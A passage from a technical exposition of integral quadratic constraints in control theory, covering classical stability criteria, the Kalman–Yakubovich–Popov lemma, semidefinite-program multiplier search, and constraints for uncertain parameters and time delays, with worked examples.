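*Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (Carrasco and Seiler, 2017) extended the comparison to loops of two nonlinear systems. If Π₁₁ is positive and Π₂₂ is negative at every frequency, both with a margin, a suitable filter turns both inequalities into hard ones, which hold at every finite time. The proof then needs no homotopy.

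The homotopy requires the loop to be well-posed for every τ. When G does not respond instantaneously and Δ applies a function with bounded slope, this condition holds because the loop is an ordinary differential equation with a unique solution for each τ. Chaffey and colleagues remove the condition for components with finite incremental gain, meaning that the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. If the closed loop also satisfies such a bound, with the same multiple for every τ, each step of the homotopy proves that exactly one finite-energy response exists. Saturation has finite incremental gain, but a function like v·sin²v does not, because its slope is unbounded. *Scaled relative graphs* represent the gain and phase of a nonlinear component as a region in the complex plane. *Scaled Relative Graph Analysis of General Interconnections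 of SISO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a homotopy to guarantee well-posedness in a circle criterion for a general class of nonlinear operators.

The path can also start from a closed loop. Rantzer and Megretski let both G and Δ change continuously with τ, provided that the loop at τ = 0 is stable and the two inequalities hold all along the path. They also treat components with infinite gain, such as an ideal relay, by enclosing them in an inner feedback loop whose gain is finite.

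### Classical criteria as choices of Π

Several stability criteria from the 1960s correspond to particular multipliers. In the table, G and Δ each have one input and one output, and G must satisfy its condition with a margin.

| Criterion | Known about Δ | Π | Condition on G at every frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | gain at most 1 | [1, 0; 0, −1] | magnitude below 1 |
| Passivity | ∫uv dt ≥ 0 | [0, 1; 1, 0] | Re G < 0 |
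| Circle | sector [α, β] | [−2αβ, α + β; α + β, −2] | G(jω) inside a circle |
| Popov | sector [0, 1], unchanging function | [0, 1 + jλω; 1 − jλω, −2] | Re G + λω Im G < 1 |

If v is a voltage and u a current, the passivity criterion describes a Δ that absorbs energy overall, as a resistor does. Re G must be negative because the loop equations contain no minus sign. Taken literally, the condition fails for any G whose response vanishes at high frequency, because Re G then tends to zero and leaves no margin. An upper sector limit fixes this by making the lower right entry of Π negative.

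The circle criterion gets its name from the case α < 0 < β, where G(jω) must stay inside the circle whose diameter runs from 1/α to 1/β. For the sector [−1, 1], this is the small-gain condition. When α is zero, the allowed region becomes the half-plane Re G < 1/β. The corner entry −2αβ is nonnegative only if the sector contains the zero function, which matches the requirement that the constraint hold at τ = 0.

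Popov's criterion adds a second constraint to the sector bound. If u = φ(v) and φ does not change with time, then v̇φ(v) is the time derivative of Φ(v), where Φ is the integral of φ. So if v starts at zero and returns to zero, ∫v̇u dt = 0. Because this is an equality, one can add any multiple λ of it, positive or negative, to the sector constraint. The resulting multiplier grows with ω, but the theorem requires a bounded one. To make it bounded, Megretski and Rantzer place the filter 1/(s + 1) in front of Δ and multiply G by s + 1 to compensate.

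### Combining constraints

If Δ satisfies several IQCs, it also satisfies the one defined by x₁Π₁ + … + xₙΠₙ for any nonnegative numbers x₁, …, xₙ, because a sum of nonnegative integrals is nonnegative. G has to pass the frequency test for only one such combination, even if it fails the test for each constraint separately. Adding another IQC that Δ satisfies therefore never makes the test harder to pass.

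Combining constraints is also how the theorem handles several uncertain components at once. In the motor loop, Δ contains the saturation u₁ = sat(v₁) and the model error u₂ = δ(v₂), where δ amplifies at no frequency. Take twice the sector expression u₁(v₁ − u₁) for the amplifier, and add x(|v̂₂|² − |û₂|²) for the error. Because the bound on δ holds at each frequency separately, the weight x can be a different positive number at each frequency. With v₁ = −kM(u₁ + u₂) and v₂ = Wu₁, the frequency test becomes

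2 + 2k Re M > x|W|² + k²|M|²/x.

The right side is smallest at x = k|M|/|W|, where it equals 2k|M||W|. The motor loop is therefore stable if, with a margin,

Re M(jω) − |W(jω)M(jω)| > −1/k at every frequency.

Without the model error, the circle criterion would require only Re M > −1/k. The error turns each point M(jω) into a disk of radius |WM|, which contains every value the real motor's response could take at that frequency. The whole disk must lie to the right of the vertical line through −1/k.

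A stability result proved by other means can also supply an IQC. Suppose a method such as a nonquadratic Lyapunov function proves that a particular loop of G₀ and Δ is stable and that ‖v‖² ≤ d‖f‖² for every disturbance f. In that loop f = v − G₀Δ(v), so the bound compares the energies of two signals formed from the input and output of Δ, which makes it an IQC for Δ. Megretski and Rantzer apply this to a coefficient that varies arbitrarily fast between −1 and 1. The obvious constraint for this coefficient only bounds its gain by 1. The new IQC can carry more information, and it also applies when the same coefficient appears in a larger system.

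### The saturating loop without delay

In Megretski and Rantzer's saturating loop, G = −kP and Δ = sat, with P(s) = s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1). The magnitude and real part of P are

|P(jω)|² = ω⁴/(1 + ω⁶), Re P(jω) = (2ω⁴ − ω²)/(1 + ω⁶).

The small-gain criterion requires k|P| < 1. The magnitude |P| peaks at about 0.727, where ω⁶ = 2, so the limit on k is 1.37. The same limit holds with any constant delay, because a delay changes only phase and the criterion depends only on magnitude.

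Without a delay, the circle criterion requires Re P > −1/k. The minimum of Re P is about −0.1231, near ω = 0.49, so the criterion holds for k up to 8.12.

Popov's criterion requires Re P + λω Im P > −1/k for some λ, where Im P = ω³(2 − ω²)/(1 + ω⁶). A positive λ raises the left side near ω = 0.49, where Im P is positive. But at high frequencies ω Im P tends to −1, so the left side tends to −λ, and λ cannot exceed 1/k. The best choice is λ ≈ 0.112, which raises the limit on k to 8.90.

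Zames and Falb proved that every odd function (one with φ(−v) = −φ(v)) whose slopes lie between 0 and 1 satisfies the IQC with

Π = [0, 1 + H; 1 + H\*, −2(1 + Re H)],

provided that the absolute value of H's impulse response integrates to at most 1. The frequency test then becomes

k Re[(1 + H\*)P] + 1 + Re H > 0.

Megretski and Rantzer choose H(s) = −1/(s + 1), whose impulse response is −e⁻ᵗ and just meets the limit. At low frequencies, P(jω) lies close to the negative real axis, which is what defeats the circle criterion. The factor 1 + H\* turns it by almost 90 degrees, just far enough to give it a positive real part. The denominator of P factors as (s + 1)(s² + s + 1), and after some cancellation the test reads

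kω⁴/(1 + ω⁶) + ω²/(1 + ω²) > 0.

Both terms are positive for every k > 0 and every nonzero ω. At ω = 0 both vanish, so the theorem's required margin is missing. Multiplying H by a factor slightly less than 1 restores the margin. A factor of 0.9 is enough for k = 10, and 0.995 is enough for k = 1000. A suitable factor exists for every k > 0, so the loop is stable for all such k. The scaled multiplier also meets the requirements of the older theory. Before scaling, 1 + H = s/(s + 1), which lacks the required factorization because its inverse is infinite at frequency zero.

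## The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma: from a test at every frequency to a semidefinite program

The stability theorem requires an inequality on G to hold at every frequency. A computer can check the inequality at any finite number of frequencies, but a violation may lie between two of them. For example, suppose the lightly damped vibration G(s) = 0.004s/(s² + 0.002s + 1) is in a loop with saturation. On the grid ω = 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, the magnitude of G never exceeds about 0.2, so the loop seems to pass the small-gain test easily. But at ω = 1, halfway between two grid points, the magnitude is 2. The loop is unstable, because small signals obey v̈ − 0.002v̇ + v = 0 and grow.

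A finer grid would detect this peak, but no grid is fine enough for every system. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma replaces the inequalities at all frequencies with a single linear matrix inequality (LMI).

### The lemma for strict inequalities

Write G as a differential equation, ẋ = Ax + Bu, with output v = Cx + Du. If u is a sine wave of frequency ω, the complex amplitudes of the state and the input satisfy jωx = Ax + Bu. Substituting v = Cx + Du into the frequency test turns its left side into a quadratic expression in x and u,

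q(x, u) = [x; u]\*M[x; u],

where M is a constant symmetric matrix. (If the multiplier varies with frequency, x must also include the states of a filter, as in an example below.) The lemma then states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. q(x, u) < 0 for every nonzero pair (x, u) that satisfies jωx = Ax + Bu at some real ω, and for every pair with x = 0 and u ≠ 0.
2. Some symmetric matrix P makes [PA + AᵀP, PB; BᵀP, 0] + M negative definite.

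The pairs with x = 0 represent infinite frequency, at which the state is too slow to respond. Including them ensures that a strict inequality always has the margin ε that the stability theorem requires. An expression like −1/(1 + ω²) is negative at every finite frequency but has no margin, because it approaches zero as ω grows. *KYP Lemma for Non-Strict Inequalities and the associated Minimax Theorem* (Megretski, 2018) states this version of the lemma, with x = 0 included, for arbitrary A and B, so A need not be stable.

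According to Gusev's *Parameter-Dependent S-Procedure And Yakubovich Lemma* (2006), Yakubovich proved the strict lemma in 1962 for systems with one input and in 1964 for systems with several. Kalman treated non-strict inequalities in 1963, and Popov independently extended the result to several inputs in 1964. Kalman called the strict result Yakubovich's lemma, and Gusev considers that name historically more correct.

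### Why it is true

One direction takes a line of algebra. Multiply the matrix in condition 2 by the pair (x, u) from both sides. The terms with P add up to

x\*P(Ax + Bu) + (Ax + Bu)\*Px.

If jωx = Ax + Bu, the terms with P sum to jωx\*Px − jωx\*Px = 0, which leaves q(x, u) < 0. These terms also vanish at infinite frequency, because x is zero there.

A stability proof by IQCs needs only this direction, as Scholl points out, whereas in an argument that starts from a Lyapunov function, the converse shows when a suitable P exists. Once the solver returns a P, one can check without trusting the solver that the matrix in the LMI is negative definite, if necessary in exact rational arithmetic. The converse guarantees that the LMI is no more conservative than the frequency test.

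To prove the converse, suppose that no P satisfies the LMI. As P varies, the left side of the LMI sweeps out a flat set of matrices that never meets the convex set of negative definite ones, so a hyperplane separates the two. This hyperplane corresponds to a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix V with

trace(MV) ≥ 0 and XY\* + YX\* = 0,

where X = [I, 0]V^½ and Y = [A, B]V^½. *Primal robustness and semidefinite cones* (2015) gets the corresponding matrix in discrete time from a standard theorem of alternatives for semidefinite programs (SDPs), by which exactly one of P and V exists. One can picture V as the average over time of the products of the entries of (x, u) along some signal. The equation for X and Y then says that the average size of the state does not drift.

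The last step is to find a single frequency in this average where condition 1 fails. The equation implies that (X + Y)(X + Y)\* = (X − Y)(X − Y)\*, so X + Y = (X − Y)U for some unitary matrix U, the complex counterpart of a rotation. Let w be an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue e^(jθ), and let (x, u) = V^½w. A short calculation gives Ax + Bu = jωx with ω = tan(θ/2), or x = 0 if θ is 180 degrees. Each eigenvector therefore yields a sine wave that the system can sustain. The values of q for these waves add up to trace(MV), which is not negative, so q ≥ 0 for at least one nonzero wave, and condition 1 fails at that wave's frequency.

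*H infinity Analysis Revisited* (You and Gattami, 2014) gives this decomposition in discrete time and turns it into an algorithm. The algorithm returns both the gain and the sine wave that achieves it, so an engineer learns which frequency causes a bad result. In *On Integral Linear Constraints on Convex Cones* (Vladu, Megretski and Rantzer, 2026), the separating hyperplane appears in a more general theorem that implies both the non-strict KYP lemma and a gain test for positive systems.

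### A scalar example

Let G(s) = 1/(s + 1), so that ẋ = −x + u and v = x. The gain is less than γ if |v|² − γ²|u|² < 0 at every frequency, with a margin. Here M = [1, 0; 0, −γ²], P is a single number p, and the LMI requires

[1 − 2p, p; p, −γ²] to be negative definite.

This holds exactly when p > ½ and γ²(2p − 1) > p², or

γ² > p²/(2p − 1).

The right side is smallest at p = 1, where it equals 1. The LMI therefore has a solution exactly when γ > 1. The true gain is also 1, since |G(jω)|² = 1/(1 + ω²) peaks at ω = 0.

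For γ = 1.1, any p between about 0.71 and 1.71 works. As γ decreases to 1, this interval shrinks to the single point p = 1. At γ = 1 and p = 1, the matrix gives the quadratic form −(x − u)², which is zero when x = u. This holds in steady state under a constant input, which is the signal for which the system reaches its gain.

### The sign of P

In this example p had to be positive. More generally, if A is stable and the upper left block of M is positive semidefinite, then PA + AᵀP must be negative definite, so P is positive definite by Lyapunov's theorem. The lemma itself does not restrict the sign of P.

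With the same G and M = [−4, 2; 2, −1], q = −|2x − u|². At every frequency, 2x − u is u multiplied by (1 − jω)/(1 + jω), which has magnitude 1, so q = −|u|² and the frequency test passes. The LMI holds if and only if p is between −2 and 0.

However, this M comes from the constraint −∫(2v − u)² dt ≥ 0, which the amplifier u = 2v satisfies. With that amplifier, the loop is Rantzer and Megretski's unstable example, ẋ = x, with the factor of 2 moved from G to Δ. The function px² decreases along every nonzero solution only because p is negative and x² grows. The stability theorem does not apply, because the constraint fails for every smaller amplifier gain. A solution of the LMI establishes only the theorem's frequency inequality, and the other two conditions must be proved separately.

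Requiring P to be positive definite would exclude this case, but it would also reject valid certificates. Adding [P₀A + AᵀP₀, P₀B; BᵀP₀, 0] to M leaves q unchanged at every frequency but shifts every solution P by −P₀. In the example, M = [0, 0; 0, −1] also gives q = −|u|², and the solutions P are then the numbers between 0 and 2. The sign of P therefore depends partly on how one writes the multiplier. For soft IQCs, which need to hold only over infinite time, Megretski and Rantzer note that the quadratic function need not be sign-definite or decrease steadily along trajectories.

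### Non-strict inequalities and limited frequency ranges

If "negative" is weakened to "not positive" in both conditions, the easy direction survives but the converse can fail. You and Gattami give a scalar example in discrete time, where the system is xₖ₊₁ = 0 with output xₖ + uₖ. After the first step the output equals the input, so the gain is 1. To prove that the squared gain is at most λ, the LMI requires

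(p − 1)(λ − 1) ≥ 1, with p > 1 and λ > 1.

For λ = 1.01, p must be at least 101, and for λ = 1.0001, it must be at least 10,001. At λ = 1 there is no solution, although the frequency inequality holds. As a solver minimizes λ, λ approaches the correct value of 1 while p grows without bound.

The classical remedy is to assume that the system is controllable, meaning that a suitable input can steer the state from any point to any other. This excludes the example, where the input does not affect the state at all. But in a robustness problem, B describes where the uncertain component acts on the system, and Scholl sees no reason why that component should be able to move every state. Scholl therefore uses a version of the lemma with two weaker assumptions: the inequality is strict for at least one frequency, and the input can affect every mode on the imaginary axis. The stability theorem needs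 a strict inequality anyway, so when proving stability, the problem in the example arises only at the exact limit of what a test can certify.

The lemma also extends to part of the frequency axis. Iwasaki and Hara proved a general version in 2005, and *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (2019) describes how the choice of two small matrices selects the frequency range. For frequencies up to ω₀, the extension adds a second unknown, a positive semidefinite matrix Q, and the condition becomes

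q(x, u) + 2 Re x\*P(Ax + Bu) + ω₀²x\*Qx − (Ax + Bu)\*Q(Ax + Bu) < 0

for all nonzero (x, u). Substituting jωx = Ax + Bu removes P as before and leaves q(x, u) + (ω₀² − ω²)x\*Qx < 0. Inside the range the second term is nonnegative, so q must be negative. Outside it, the second term can outweigh a positive q, and the condition no longer restricts the system.

A stability proof must cover all frequencies, but it can divide them into bands and use a different P for each. This helps with constraints that hold at each frequency separately, such as the bound on the motor's model error, because their weights can also vary between bands.

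### Searching for the multiplier

So far we have taken M as given. In practice, the engineer has a family of multipliers and wants to find one that works. Because M enters the LMI linearly, a computer can solve for the multiplier's unknown coefficients and P in the same SDP.

Megretski and Rantzer's saturating loop without delay shows how. Its controlled plant can be written as

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₃, ẋ₃ = −x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃ + u,

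where x₃ is the output and v = −kx₃ is the command to the amplifier. The sector constraint contributes 2u(v − u). Popov's constraint contributes −2λuv̇, which equals 2μuẋ₃ with μ = kλ. The LMI requires

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) − 2u(kx₃ + u) + 2μuẋ₃ < 0

for all nonzero (x, u), where ẋ₃ abbreviates the expression above. The unknowns are the six distinct entries of P, the coefficient μ and the controller gain k itself. All of them enter linearly, so a single SDP finds the largest certifiable k.

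The lemma implies that the SDP must agree with the frequency test, so the SDP gives Popov's limit of about 8.90 and, when μ is fixed at zero, the circle criterion's limit of 8.12.

A multiplier with memory needs extra states. Take the Zames–Falb multiplier with H(s) = −h/(s + 1) and h between 0 and 1. In the time domain, its constraint on the saturation reads

∫ 2(v − u)(u − hξ) dt ≥ 0, where ξ̇ = −ξ + u.

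The state ξ of this filter joins x₁, x₂ and x₃ in one model with four states, so P now has ten distinct entries. The plant and the filter share the pole −1 and the same input, so the joint model is not controllable, but the strict lemma does not require controllability. The integrand contains the product of k and h, which is not linear in the unknowns, so we fix k, use the solver to search for P and h, and repeat this for other values of k. For k = 10, the factor h = 0.9 from the previous section also works.

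Megretski and Rantzer describe the general procedure. Choose basis multipliers Π₁, …, Π_N and set Π = w₁Π₁ + … + w_NΠ_N with unknown weights. Then build one state-space model that contains G and all the filters in the basis, which gives common matrices A and B and a matrix M_q for each Π_q. The SDP is to find P and the weights such that

[PA + AᵀP, PB; BᵀP, 0] + w₁M₁ + … + w_NM_N is negative definite.

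Further conditions on the weights must ensure that Δ satisfies the IQC defined by Π. Often w_q ≥ 0 is enough. For the motor's model error, the weight may be any positive function of frequency, and one can parametrize it as ψ\*Sψ, where ψ = (1, 1/(1 + jω)) and S is an unknown positive semidefinite matrix. This gives the weights S₁₁ + (2S₁₂ + S₂₂)/(1 + ω²). Adding entries to ψ gives more flexible weights. *Robust stability and performance analysis based on integral quadratic constraints*, by Veenman, Scherer and Köroglu, surveys such parametrizations for many kinds of component.

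The valid multipliers for a given Δ usually form an infinite-dimensional set, and a finite basis reaches only part of it. If the SDP has no solution, the lemma rules out every multiplier in the chosen family but none outside it. Enlarging the basis helps, but each filter adds states. P has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n states, which is 55 for ten states and 5,050 for a hundred. (On large neural networks the solver's cost becomes a main obstacle.)

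*A Frequency-Domain Analysis of Inexact Gradient Methods* (Gannot, 2019) avoids P by working directly with the frequency inequality, and derives formulas for convergence rates by hand. When the multiplier is fixed, one can also solve an algebraic Riccati equation instead of the LMI. According to Scholl, this is efficient even for very large systems, but the LMI makes it easier to optimize parameters at the same time.

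### Software

Several MATLAB toolboxes automate the construction. An older one is IQCβ, which Nilsson (2016) presented in a lecture at Lund, *IQC toolbox*. Veenman's *IQClab* analyzes robustness and designs controllers. The currently listed version, 3.5.0, runs on MATLAB R2019b and later and works with different solvers.

Fry, Mulford and Laouar (2022) introduced iqcToolbox, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's open-source software for testing stability and performance and for bounding the states that a system can reach. According to its documentation, the library lacks many published IQCs, and the developers invite outside researchers to add them. A user whose component is not in the library has to supply a multiplier and prove that the component satisfies the IQC it defines.

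## Constraints proved for unmodeled dynamics, varying parameters and time delays

Each kind of component needs its own proof that it satisfies an IQC. A multiplier Π is valid for a class of components if the integral it defines is nonnegative for every component in the class. Knowing more about a component narrows its class, which removes conditions on Π and so can only add valid multipliers.

A mass on a spring of uncertain stiffness shows how much this can be worth. Its position x obeys

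ẍ + 0.2ẋ + (1 − aδ)x = 0, with |δ| ≤ 1,

where a is the largest deviation of the stiffness from its nominal value of 1. With v = x and u = δx, the nominal system is G(s) = a/(s² + 0.2s + 1). Its magnitude peaks at about 5.03a, near ω = 1.

### Unmodeled dynamics and constant parameters

Suppose that δ is not a number but an unknown stable linear time-invariant system with gain at most 1, like the model error of the motor. The bound |û| ≤ |v̂| again holds at each frequency separately, so any bounded weight x(ω) ≥ 0 gives a valid multiplier

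Π = [x(ω), 0; 0, −x(ω)].

This constraint limits the size of the response but not its phase. In a loop with one such component, the weight cancels and the test becomes |G| < 1, which holds for the spring when a is below 0.199. No test can certify a larger a for the whole class, because some δ in the class would then have the phase that sustains the resonance.

If δ is a constant real number, û = δv̂ and the product v̂\*û is real. An imaginary coefficient in front of it then adds nothing to the integral, so every multiplier

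Π = [x(ω), jy(ω); −jy(ω), −x(ω)]

is valid, where y can have either sign. The frequency test becomes

x(|G|² − 1) + 2y Im G < 0.

Wherever G has an imaginary part, a large enough y of the opposite sign to that part satisfies this condition, so |G| must be less than 1 only at frequencies where G is real. The spring's G is real only at ω = 0, where it equals a, and in the limit of infinite frequency, where it tends to zero. The test therefore proves stability for every a below 1. This limit is exact, because at a = 1 the stiffness can fall to zero.

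Pfifer and Seiler (2015), in *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems*, interpret such multipliers geometrically. If the lower right entry of Π is negative, the constraint confines the component's frequency response to a disk in the complex plane. For unmodeled dynamics, this is the unit disk. For a constant parameter, each ratio y/x gives a different disk centered on the imaginary axis, with an edge that passes through −1 and 1. Only the real numbers from −1 to 1 lie in all of these disks.

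When one constant parameter multiplies several signals, x becomes a positive semidefinite Hermitian matrix X(jω), and jy becomes a matrix Y(jω) with Y\* = −Y.

### Parameters that change with time

A varying parameter moves energy from one frequency to another. For example, multiplying a wave of frequency ω by cos ω₀t produces waves at ω + ω₀ and ω − ω₀. As a result, a constraint that weights some frequencies more heavily than others can fail.

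If δ(t) may vary arbitrarily fast, Megretski and Rantzer keep only constant real matrices, with X = Xᵀ positive semidefinite and Y = −Yᵀ. The constraints from X and Y both hold at every instant, because vᵀXv − uᵀXu = (1 − δ²)vᵀXv ≥ 0 and vᵀYu = δvᵀYv = 0. With a single signal, Y must be zero, so only the gain bound remains and the spring's certified limit falls back to 0.199.

This time the limit is conservative. The most harmful δ(t) stiffens the spring while the mass moves toward the center and softens it while the mass moves away. Solving the equation for this case shows that the oscillation grows only if a exceeds about 0.31. Between 0.199 and 0.31 the spring is stable for every δ(t), but the gain bound cannot prove it.

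With several fast parameters, one can describe their possible values by a polytope of matrices Δ, which might be a cube. The multiplier [Q, S; Sᵀ, R] is valid if R is negative semidefinite and

Q + SΔ + ΔᵀSᵀ + ΔᵀRΔ

is positive definite at each corner. Since the expression is concave in Δ, checking the corners is enough. Megretski and Rantzer prove that this test succeeds exactly when a single quadratic Lyapunov function works for all the parameter values. The advantage is computational. With 20 states and five parameters there are 32 corners, and the direct search for a Lyapunov function uses matrix inequalities of total size 640, whereas the IQC version needs 185.

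A filter H commutes with the parameter δ if filtering a signal and then multiplying it by δ gives the same result as multiplying first. In that case Hu = δHv, so Hu has no more energy than Hv and the weight |H|² is valid. A constant parameter commutes with every filter, while an arbitrary δ(t) commutes only with multiplication by a constant. A parameter that repeats with period T lies between these cases. It commutes with a delay of T, and therefore with filters built from delays of T, 2T and so on. The weights from these filters repeat along the frequency axis with period 2π/T.

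Now suppose that δ changes slowly, with |δ̇| ≤ d. If h is the filter's impulse response, the difference between the two orders is

(δH − Hδ)v(t) = ∫ h(s)[δ(t) − δ(t − s)]v(t − s) ds.

The bracket is at most d|s| in size because of the rate limit, and at most 2 because |δ| ≤ 1. The difference, called the commutator, therefore has a gain of at most

ρ = ∫ |h(s)| min(2, d|s|) ds.

It follows that ‖Hu‖ ≤ ‖Hv‖ + ρ‖v‖. Squaring this yields a valid multiplier for every ε > 0:

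Π = [(1 + ε)(|H|² + ρ²/ε), 0; 0, −|H|²].

A similar calculation for a filter with purely imaginary frequency response gives Π = [ρ, H; H\*, 0]. In both cases, ρ compensates for treating a varying parameter as constant.

As d tends to zero, ρ does too, and we recover the multipliers for a constant parameter. If h decays faster than 1/s², ρ shrinks in proportion to d. As d grows, ρ approaches its maximum of 2∫|h| ds. But a constant H has ρ = 0 for every d, so the multipliers for arbitrarily fast parameters can always be used.

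For the spring, take H(jω) = 3jω/(1 + ω²), which has ρ ≈ 3d when d is small. At d = 0.1, adding this constraint to the gain bound gives Π = [1.3, H; H\*, −1]. With a = 0.5 the frequency test then reads

0.325 < (1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω² + 0.6ω²/(1 + ω²).

The right side never falls below 0.330, so the spring is stable. At this rate the stiffness takes at least 20 time units, or about three oscillations, to go from one extreme to the other. The proof depends on the rate limit, because 0.5 is above 0.31 and the same spring can therefore be unstable when the stiffness changes arbitrarily fast.

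Jönsson and Rantzer developed constraints of this kind in *Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (1996). Köroğlu and Scherer (2005), in *Robust Stability Analysis for Structured Uncertainties with Bounded Variation Rates*, extended them in discrete time from scalar parameters to general linear operators. An operator has no derivative, so they measure its variation by again comparing two orders, applying the operator before a one-step delay and applying it after. They also left more coefficients for the solver to determine. In a numerical example with two uncertain components, this enlarged the certified region considerably, especially when the first component varied fast.

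### A constant delay of unknown length

A delay multiplies v̂ by e^(−jωτ), which has magnitude 1 for every τ. A gain bound on the delay itself therefore can't use the information that τ is at most τ₀. Instead, one can treat the delay as a direct connection plus an error u(t) = v(t − τ) − v(t). In the frequency domain û = (e^(−jωτ) − 1)v̂, and

|e^(−jωτ) − 1|² = 2 − 2cos ωτ = 4sin²(ωτ/2).

For delays up to τ₀, the worst-case bound is 4sin²(ωτ₀/2) when ωτ₀ is below π. When ωτ₀ is π or more, the bound is 4, because one of the allowed delays shifts the wave by exactly half a period.

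This bound is not a ratio of polynomials, which the KYP lemma needs, so Megretski and Rantzer replace it with the slightly larger function

ψ₀(θ) = (θ² + 0.08θ⁴)/(1 + 0.13θ² + 0.02θ⁴), where θ = ωτ₀.

It exceeds the exact bound by about 2% at θ = 1 and by at most about 12%, near θ = 4.6. For any weight x(ω) ≥ 0, the error of the delay then satisfies the IQC with

Π = x(ω)[ψ₀(ωτ₀), 0; 0, −1].

At low frequencies this bound is close to (ωτ₀)², which is small because a short delay hardly affects a slow signal. The bound does not restrict the direction of the error, so it allows a whole disk around zero, although the values of e^(−jωτ) − 1 lie on a circle of radius 1 around −1. A delay also preserves magnitude, so |v̂ + û| = |v̂|, and a second constraint uses this to confine the error to the disk of radius 1 around −1.

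The error lies in the intersection of the two disks, and Pfifer and Seiler point out that weighted sums of two such constraints describe this intersection without loss. With three or more constraints, some loss is possible. The smallest disk also does not always give the best stability limit, so they recommend supplying many constraints and using the solver to find the weights.

### The saturating loop with a delay

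Megretski and Rantzer's loop can now include its delay. The uncertain components are u₁ = sat(v₁) and the error u₂ of the delay, and the nominal equations are

v₁ = −k(Pu₁ + u₂), v₂ = Pu₁.

For the saturation, take the same Zames–Falb multiplier as before, with H(s) = −1/(s + 1), and write N = 1 + H. Add the ψ₀ constraint with weight x and eliminate u₂, as for the motor's model error. The test becomes

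x|P|²ψ₀ + k²|N|²/x < 2 Re N + 2k Re(N\*P).

The left side is smallest when x = k|N|/(|P|√ψ₀). With this H, Re N equals |N|², and P/N simplifies to B(s) = s/(s² + s + 1), whose real part on the imaginary axis is |B|². What remains is

k(|B|√ψ₀(ωτ₀) − |B|²) < 1 at every frequency.

The best x is unbounded at very low and very high frequencies, but a bounded weight also works there. Scaling H by slightly less than 1 again gives the margin at ω = 0. ψ₀ is zero when there is no delay, so the result is the same as before. For nonzero delays, evaluating it over all frequencies gives the limits in the second column below. The limits in the third column also use the constraint that the delay preserves magnitude.

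| Longest delay τ₀ | k certified with ψ₀ alone | k certified with both constraints | k above which the loop is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 0.2 | 5.97 | 6.76 | 8.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.68 | 3.07 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 2.43 |

The last column comes from the unsaturated loop, which is linear and describes the system's behavior for small signals. This loop becomes unstable when kP(jω)e^(−jωτ₀) = −1 at some frequency. For values between the third and fourth columns, these constraints do not determine whether the system is stable.

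At least at long delays, some of the conservatism comes from using only one H. As τ₀ grows, the certified k drops toward 1, whereas the small-gain test allows 1.37 for any delay. A search over several multipliers would cover both results and give the larger k. Even at τ₀ = 1, though, the certified gain is well above the small-gain limit.

### Delays that vary

A time-varying delay can output a signal with more energy than its input. In *Robust Stability Analysis of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Delays*, Kao and Rantzer (2005) send a pulse of height 1 and length ε into a delay that starts at zero and grows by one second per second until it reaches τ₀. While the delay grows, the output stays at the input's value at time zero. The output pulse therefore has length τ₀ + ε, and the ratio of output energy to input energy is 1 + τ₀/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, however small τ₀ >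 0 is.

Bounding the rate does. Let |τ̇| ≤ d < 1 and substitute s = t − τ(t) in the output energy. Since ds is at least (1 − d)dt,

∫ |v(t − τ(t))|² dt ≤ (1/(1 − d)) ∫ |v(s)|² ds,

and the gain is at most 1/√(1 − d). A different bound needs no limit on the rate. The error v(t − τ) − v(t) is minus the integral of v̇ over a window no longer than τ₀, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most τ₀ times the size of v̇. According to Kao and Rantzer, neither bound can be improved.

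Pfifer and Seiler relate the resulting multipliers to the disks for a constant delay. At d = 0.5, for instance, the radius of the disk around −1 grows from 1 to 1.41, and the high-frequency bound on the error grows from 2 to 2.41. They add that this picture is only a guide, because a varying delay has no frequency response and its constraints hold only after integration over all frequencies. A related multiplier covers rates up to 2. (When the rate exceeds 1, older values of the signal can arrive after newer ones, as in a network that delivers packets out of order.)

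Frequency-dependent weights again require a commutator, here the difference between applying a filter before and after a varying delay. Kao and Rantzer show that this difference has the delay's rate of change, τ̇, as a factor, so a slowly changing delay almost commutes with the filter.

They test their method on the system

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ − x₁(t − τ), ẋ₂ = −0.9x₂ − x₁(t − τ) − x₂(t − τ).

For a constant delay, the exact limit is τ = 6.17. If the delay may vary at any rate, the second bound certifies delays up to 1. With e = x₂(t) − x₂(t − τ), the second equation without its x₁ term is ẋ₂ = −1.9x₂ + e. The transfer function from e to ẋ₂ is s/(s + 1.9), which has gain 1, and the gain from ẋ₂ back to e is at most τ₀, so the loop gain is below 1 when τ₀ < 1. The same argument applies to x₁, which affects x₂ but is not affected by it.

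Kao and Rantzer plotted the certified delays for rates between 0 and 1. All of them lie below 4.5, even near d = 0, where the true limit is 6.17. They used only constant multipliers here and expected frequency-dependent ones to do better. Fridman and Shaked's criterion, based on Lyapunov functionals, gave the same limits. The IQC version has the advantage that one can add nonlinearities and other uncertain components without a new derivation.

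### Several components in one test

If Δ consists of separate components Δ₁ and Δ₂, with multipliers Π and Π′, one places the corresponding entries side by side:

[Π₁₁, 0, Π₁₂, 0; 0, Π′₁₁, 0, Π′₁₂; Π₁₂\*, 0, Π₂₂, 0; 0, Π′₁₂\*, 0, Π′₂₂].

The integral for this matrix is the sum of the two separate integrals, so it is nonnegative. For the delayed saturating loop the entries are

Π₁₁ = 0, Π₁₂ = 1 + H, Π₂₂ = −2(1 + Re H),

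Π′₁₁ = xψ₀, Π′₁₂ = 0, Π′₂₂ = −x.

Each component keeps its own free weights, and the coupling between components enters only through G. More components simply mean more diagonal entries.

When unmodeled dynamics are time-invariant, their weight can vary with frequency. In the motor loop, this allowed the weight on the model error to take its best value at each frequency. If that error could vary arbitrarily with time, the weight would have to be the same at all frequencies, which could shrink the certified range of k but not enlarge it.

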